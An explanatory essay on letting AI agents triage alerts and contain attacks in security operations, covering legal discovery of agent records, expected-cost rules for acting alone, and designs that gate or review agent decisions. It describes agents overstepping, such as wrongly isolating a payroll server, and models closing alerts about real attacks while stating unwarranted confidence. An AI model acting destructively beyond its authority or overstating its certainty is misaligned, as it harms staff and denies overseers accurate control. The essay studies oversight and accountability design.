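Courts are less predictable about conversations with a chatbot after the incident. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use documents a fraud defendant had created with Anthropic's Claude while thinking through his defence. He ruled this way because Claude isn't a lawyer, the consumer service's terms didn't promise confidentiality, and the defendant's lawyers hadn't told him to use it. In the same month, in the employment case *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff who was representing herself hand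 over information about her use of AI tools. The court treated that use as her own preparation for litigation.

The two rulings concern different kinds of cases, and neither binds other courts. A head of security who asks a public chatbot whether the company could be liable for the late wages should assume that the employees' lawyers may read the conversation, so it is safer to ask the company's lawyer.

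### The incentive to record less

This gives a company a reason to keep thin records. If the agent closed an alert about a real attack after two hurried searches, a claimant would find evidence of that in a full record, but not in one that contains only "benign".

US law does little to prevent gaps in the record of an AI agent's searches. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it loses them and can't replace them, a judge can order measures to repair the harm. If it destroyed them to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against it. But the rule doesn't punish a company for never having saved the agent's searches, or for deleting them on a routine schedule before anyone expected a dispute.

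Keeping sparse records is still unwise for most companies, because they can't know in advance which side of a dispute they will be on. A detailed record may embarrass the payroll company after a missed attack, but the company would need that record in a dispute with the vendor after a mistaken isolation. Without it, the company can't show what the agent had access to, what it searched for or which rule let it act. A claimant suing the company may still get the server's logs, the vendor's copy of the analysis and the testimony of whoever was on shift. Where the company has to prove that its security was adequate, as under the GDPR, a lack of records weakens its case.

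This argument is weakest for a company that knows its agent performs badly. Such a company may well save money by recording less, so a legal duty to record would change its behaviour more than advice would.

Companies can reduce the risk without recording less by separating facts from legal analysis. The agent's searches, verdicts and actions go into an ordinary business record, which the company keeps for a fixed period and expects to disclose. If lawyers need an investigation for a lawsuit, they commission it separately for that purpose and limit who sees it. Their report can then discuss who was at fault, while the Saturday record shows what the agent did. Target did something similar after its 2013 breach. One team investigated for the business and another for its lawyers, and a federal court protected most of the second team's work from disclosure.

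## Which decisions should the AI be allowed to make alone?

The payroll agent isolated the server without asking anyone because the head of security had set a rule that let it act alone at a confidence of 0.90 or higher. That rule is based only on the model's confidence score. It does not account for the harm the isolation would cause, how soon someone could undo it, or what an intruder could do while the agent waited for approval.

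### What to ask about each action

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists five properties of an action that should limit how much software may do alone:

- Consequence: how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
- Reversibility: whether someone can undo it, and how quickly.
- Time: whether the decision must come sooner than a competent person could review it.
- Verifiability: whether something independent of the model can check the verdict.
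- Exposure: whether an attacker can influence the information behind the decision.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor in deciding which actions an AI may take alone. Under Ghanem's framework, software may isolate a production machine without human approval only if the machine can be restored automatically and someone has tested the restoration. Otherwise, a person must approve each isolation. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

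An action that is easy to reverse can still cause permanent harm. Ghanem counts alert triage among the tasks ready for more autonomy. Anyone can reopen a closed alert with a click, but wrong closures usually go unnoticed, and the intruder may have copied the data before anyone reopens the alert. A wrongly isolated laptop is easier to correct because its owner will report the problem.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) turns reversibility into a score, for software that repairs failing computer services rather than responding to attacks:

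*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*<sub>max</sub>) × (1 − *r*)

The action's blast radius, *B*, is how much of the system it could disturb, and *B*<sub>max</sub> is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration. The value *r* measures how easily someone can undo that type of action, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for rolling back a configuration. The software acts alone if *RC* is at least 0.6. A restart passes if its blast radius is less than about 44% of the largest one, so adding a more destructive option to the list can make the same restart look safe. A security team would do better to measure harm on a fixed scale, such as money.

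### A rule for acting alone

If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, the AI should act alone when

*p* × (harm of waiting) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of a wrong action).

This principle is much older than AI agents. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives its general form, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) used expected cost to decide how to operate attack-detection software.

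If the AI doesn't act alone, it asks a person, so the harm of waiting is only the extra damage an attacker does before that person decides. This harm is greater when the attacker is fast or the approver is slow. The harm of a wrong action is the damage it does until someone reverses it. The AI should act alone only if *p* is at least the harm of a wrong action divided by the sum of the two harms.

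Here is the rule with invented sums, including $50 for each of the 4,000 late payments:

| Action and circumstances | Harm of waiting | Harm of a wrong action | Act alone if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | $20,000 | $200 | 1% |
| Isolate the payroll server. An analyst is on call but can't reconnect it before Monday | $100,000 | $200,000 | 67% |
| Isolate the payroll server. The analyst can reconnect it before the payroll run | $100,000 | $5,000 | 5% |
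| Isolate the payroll server. Nobody is available until Monday | $800,000 | $200,000 | 20% |

A quick way to reconnect the payroll server lowers the threshold for isolating it from 67% to 5%, without any change to the model. Having nobody on call also lowers the threshold, because an intruder would have the whole weekend to do damage. A company that saves money on weekend cover therefore has to accept either more mistaken isolations or more damage from real attacks.

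*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) calculates a similar threshold using figures from a study of the casino company MGM Resorts. Containment costs $15 million, the expected loss is $92.58 million, and the probability that the attacker's method works is about 0.739. The threshold is 15 / (0.739 × 92.58), or about 0.219. The formula counts the cost of containment even when the attack is real, because the systems go offline either way. The rule above gives the same answer if that cost is first subtracted from the harm of waiting. In the modelled attack, the estimated probability crossed the threshold after 58 seconds. A head of security who sets a threshold in advance has to guess the losses, so its accuracy depends on those guesses.

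### When the model's confidence is wrong

The payroll agent stated a confidence of 0.93, which is above every threshold in the table. But a well-calibrated model would be right in about 93% of the verdicts it gives at that confidence. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a language model learns how people express certainty, which is a poor guide to how often its answers are correct. All three are affiliated with a company, Duo Dimensio, and the paper promotes a different class of model.

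Suppose that only 16% of such verdicts are right, the same as the share of flagged alerts that were real in the worked example of 1,000 alerts. An agent following the rule would still isolate the laptop, and it would still isolate the payroll server if the analyst could reconnect it in time, but it would no longer isolate the server in the other two cases. If the analyst couldn't reconnect the server before Monday, isolating it would cost an average of $168,000 in mistakes, while waiting would cost an average of $16,000 in extra damage. An agent that treated 0.93 as the probability that the verdict was right would isolate the server anyway.

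Canale measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18. The small models that Canale trained gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, because every training example had that figure, so a rule that required a confidence of 0.9 blocked none of their answers.

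A company can instead use its own records to count how often the agent's past verdicts were right for each type of action. It may soon have enough laptop isolations for a useful estimate, but it will probably never have enough payroll server isolations, which is a reason to keep a person involved in that decision or make the action easy to undo.

The rule also applies to closing alerts. If a review costs $20 of an analyst's time and a missed attack costs $100,000, closing an alert without review makes sense only if the chance of an attack is below about 1 in 5,000. In the worked example, about one in 1,900 of the alerts the AI closed was an attack, so the AI would fail this test. However, most SOCs can't review every alert, and an analyst's time is worth more than $20 if another alert in the queue is more likely to be real. These SOCs need an AI that closes alerts more carefully.

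### AIDA: commit, challenge, judge

AIDA, the design that Tsegai and colleagues tested on ALERT-BENCH, decides only whether to close an alert or pass it to an analyst. It does not contain attacks. It works in up to three rounds:

1. A language-model agent called the Strategist chooses what to look up. An ordinary program runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
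2. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a verdict and cite the records that support it.
3. A second agent, the Adversary, sees the verdict and the records but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for contradictions and for missing information that could change the verdict.
4. A third agent, the Judge, decides. To pass the alert on, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To close it, the Judge needs evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete search. It can also order another round.

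In one case, an account logged in to its mailbox seven times in three minutes. The Strategist classified this as an attack with a confidence of 0.95. The counterargument from the Adversary was that no login had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), while the best of the simpler methods missed 40.4%. AIDA sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It searched more before closing an alert than before passing one on (4.8 searches against 2.3), whereas the simpler methods searched about equally in both cases.

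The argument between the agents probably didn't cause the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time changing "attack" to "harmless". On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts. The full system raised one false alarm, compared with the Strategist's five, but processed more than five times as much text. When the Adversary had the final say, false alarms rose to nine. Separating the Judge from the Adversary therefore helped, but the experiment was too small to show that the Adversary did.

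The Adversary can't run its own searches, so it may not notice what the Strategist failed to find. In a second simulated company, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts because the Strategist had searched for a web address that appeared only once. All three agents accepted the result. Performance also depended heavily on the model. The small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attack alerts under the same procedure.

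The Judge makes the final decision but can't be held responsible for it. Whoever allowed the Judge to close that type of alert alone is responsible for the closure. An auditor would get a ledger of the evidence, verdict, challenge and decision, and could see which searches returned nothing. AIDA adds to this ledger without overwriting it, but that alone would not stop an administrator from editing the file. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review for high-impact decisions.

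### Canale's pipeline: fixed rules before the model

Canale found that a language model with a free hand removed many real attacks from the analysts' queue. The pipeline Canale recommends therefore limits in advance what the model may close:

1. Rare, severe warning signs go straight to an analyst.
2. Other signs add to a risk score for the people, machines and accounts involved.
3. If the risk is 0.9 or higher, a policy gate sends the alert to an analyst without asking the model.
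4. Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts. It can close one only by calling it benign with a confidence of at least 0.9. All others go to an analyst.

Each new sign of weight *w* changes the risk from *r* to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). Two signs of weight 0.6 in quick succession give a risk of 0.84, so the alert may go to the model. A third sign of the same weight raises the risk to about 0.94, and the alert goes to a person.

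In three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks (61%). The pipeline showed all 127 to analysts, with 5.8 false positives a day. Without Gemini, it showed them the same share of attacks but raised 17.8 false positives a day. Of the 127 attacks, 102 would have reached an analyst whatever Gemini decided, and the other 25 also reached one. Gemini closed 109 alerts about real attacks, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that stayed open.

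The perfect score did not hold in three new simulations, where the pipeline kept 57% of the attacks and Gemini removed four of the 23 that depended on its decision. The 61% figure also combines very different results for familiar and unfamiliar attacks. The pipeline kept 88% of the types for which Canale had tuned the detection rules, but only 17% of the types held out from tuning. Most of that loss occurred before the model stage, and a gate cannot protect attacks that never raised an alert.

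The gate's risk limit was more useful than its confidence condition. When Canale replaced Gemini with a small model whose confidence score was always 0.9, the confidence condition had no effect, and the model removed 15 of the 25 attacks it could decide. The other 102 attacks still reached analysts because they exceeded the risk limit or triggered a severe warning sign that bypasses the model. A limit based on something outside the model is therefore safer than one based on the model's own confidence score.

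The gate makes it clearer who is behind each decision. Whoever set the risk limit decided that a person must see the alerts above it and delegated decisions on those below it to Gemini. An auditor could recalculate the score from the stored signs and weights, but for alerts below the limit would also need Gemini's answer and the events it read.

### Designs where the language model only explains

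*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) gives the decision to a program trained by reinforcement learning. The program chooses among four kinds of lookup or ends the investigation with a verdict, which requires evidence from at least two sources. One language model then writes an explanation for the analyst, and another checks that the evidence supports the proposed action. On recorded logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 91% of what the system flagged was attack activity, and it found 87% of the labelled attack activity.

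The paper reports a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle including human approval, but the stages it times end when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, before the analyst can approve it. The language model's writing takes 60% of that time, and the decision itself takes less than a tenth of a second.

It is also unclear who authorises an action. One section requires a person to click before any change to the infrastructure. Another lets reversible containment, such as quarantining a mailbox, run automatically once the checking model approves. In that version, a language model's approval is the last step before the action, so the model does more than explain. Both versions require a person to approve disconnecting a machine, so the payroll server would have stayed online until someone did.

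SENTINEL-RL's ledger records the state of the network, the action, the time and the version of the program, and each proposed action comes with a script to undo it. An auditor could establish what happened but would struggle to explain why, because the deciding program receives the network's state as a list of 64 numbers and the explanation comes from a model that did not make the decision. Vandeventer and colleagues, who share an author with the SENTINEL-RL paper, acknowledge that tracing its decisions back to the login records involves a learned component, so nobody can look up which records led to a decision.

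*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule engine, built for schools and universities, that is easier to audit. Fixed rules set an alert's severity and the response before the language model runs, and the model can't change either. The system may block a high-risk address immediately if policy allows, refers medium risks to an administrator, and only monitors low ones. It checks a list of protected addresses twice, the second time just before acting. The payroll company could have put its server on such a list.

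The author of each decision is the person who wrote the rule or the administrator who approved the action. The system stores approvals separately from results, so a failed firewall command doesn't look like a refusal to approve it. If the system crashes during an action, it checks the firewall instead of repeating the action. If it still can't tell what happened, it leaves the case to a person.

In 30 test runs on invented cases, fixed rules and prewritten notes passed every automatic check. When a language model was added, only 18 runs passed every check, and the process took about 38 seconds longer. The model was very small, and a larger one would probably do better. The tests started from alerts already in the system, so they show that the rules ran as written but don't establish that the rules were right. A bad rule would repeat its mistake every time, and blocking one network address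 could cut off many students who share it.

### Who should own each decision

In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) borrow an idea from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only in conditions their makers have defined. A company would similarly define the systems, times, kinds of data and responses for which its agent may act. It would also record each party's role, authority and duties, and the evidence each must keep.

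One of their scenarios closely resembles the payroll case. During a large data migration that the company had approved, an agent detects software renaming many files on a critical server, mistakes it for ransomware and isolates the server. Kang and colleagues assume that the logs were complete, that a person could have intervened in time and that the rollback worked. The isolation still fails their audit, mainly because the company had not given the agent information about the migration. They would limit the agent to giving advice when information about planned changes is missing. That rule would have kept the payroll agent from acting alone, because it had no maintenance calendar.

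The scenario is a thought experiment with no measurements. Kang and colleagues mistakenly treat the agent's response as easily reversible, although it included freezing a program's account on a critical system, which is their own example of a high-impact action. If the designers of a framework can misclassify an action, a busy security team can too, so someone has to be responsible for the classification.

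For the payroll company, the duties could look like this:

| Class of action | Owner | Approver | Rollback | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | SOC manager | None for listed low-risk types, an analyst for the rest | Reopen the alert and search for what happened since | Weekly sample judged without seeing the AI's verdict, plus planted attacks |
| Isolate a laptop | Head of security | None | On-call analyst reconnects it | Every case, next working day |
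| Isolate the payroll server | Head of security, with the head of payroll | On-call analyst, after checking planned work | Rehearsed, and fast enough to save the payroll run | Every case, at once |
| Disable accounts across the company | Head of security | Two people, one of them in charge of user accounts | Rehearsed in stages | Every case, at once |
| Change the gate, the model or its instructions | Head of security | A second manager | Return to the previous version | Repeat the tests before use |

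The owner decides what the agent may do and answers for the result, even for actions that nobody approved individually. Each entry should name a person as owner and a deputy to cover holidays. Ghanem would also keep the owner independent of the team that builds or runs the models. If an outside provider runs the SOC, its analysts can be approvers, but the owner should work for the company because the company knows its own operations, such as when payroll runs.

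An AI's permission to act alone should end when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. Kang and colleagues would suspend the agent's authority if a rollback rehearsal fails or takes too long. The people who approve the AI's actions should be tested too. Ghanem suggests comparing how often they overrule the AI with how often it is known to be wrong, because an approver who never overrules a system that makes mistakes isn't reviewing its decisions.

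### Does waiting for approval help fast attackers?

Any rule that makes the defender wait for an analyst helps an attacker who needs ten minutes to encrypt a server. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment was about three times as fast as having people review every alert, and it needed 6 human reviews a day instead of 76. But it contained only about half as many attacks, and its speed didn't help with the attacks the AI misjudged.

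Ghanem proposes that the owner approve in advance a set of actions that the company can quickly reverse. The AI can take those actions immediately, while any others must wait for a person's decision or are unavailable to the AI. Ghanem predicts that, when there are many actions, checking a sample afterwards will catch more errors than asking someone to approve each one. Research on operator complacency supports this prediction, but nobody has tested it directly.

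The AI can also take a smaller step while it waits. The payroll agent could have ended the "temp-admin" session and called the analyst. This would have cut off a thief's connection, while a contractor would have lost perhaps an hour's work. For an agent that mistakes a burst of failed logins for an attack, Kang and colleagues similarly suggest slowing down login attempts or asking for extra proof of identity instead of locking everyone out. A smaller step may not stop an intruder who has another way in, but it reduces the harm of waiting for the analyst.

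Attackers can also exploit automatic action. If the AI takes the payroll server offline whenever it detects a suspicious command, an attacker can disrupt the company just by running a command that looks suspicious. Requiring a person's approval before isolating that server makes this harder.

The objection is strongest when no small step would work and nobody can answer the phone. Given the sums in the table, the company should in that case let the agent isolate the payroll server if *p* exceeds 20%, and accept that 4,000 people will sometimes be paid late. If the company doesn't want that risk, it needs to pay for someone to be on call.
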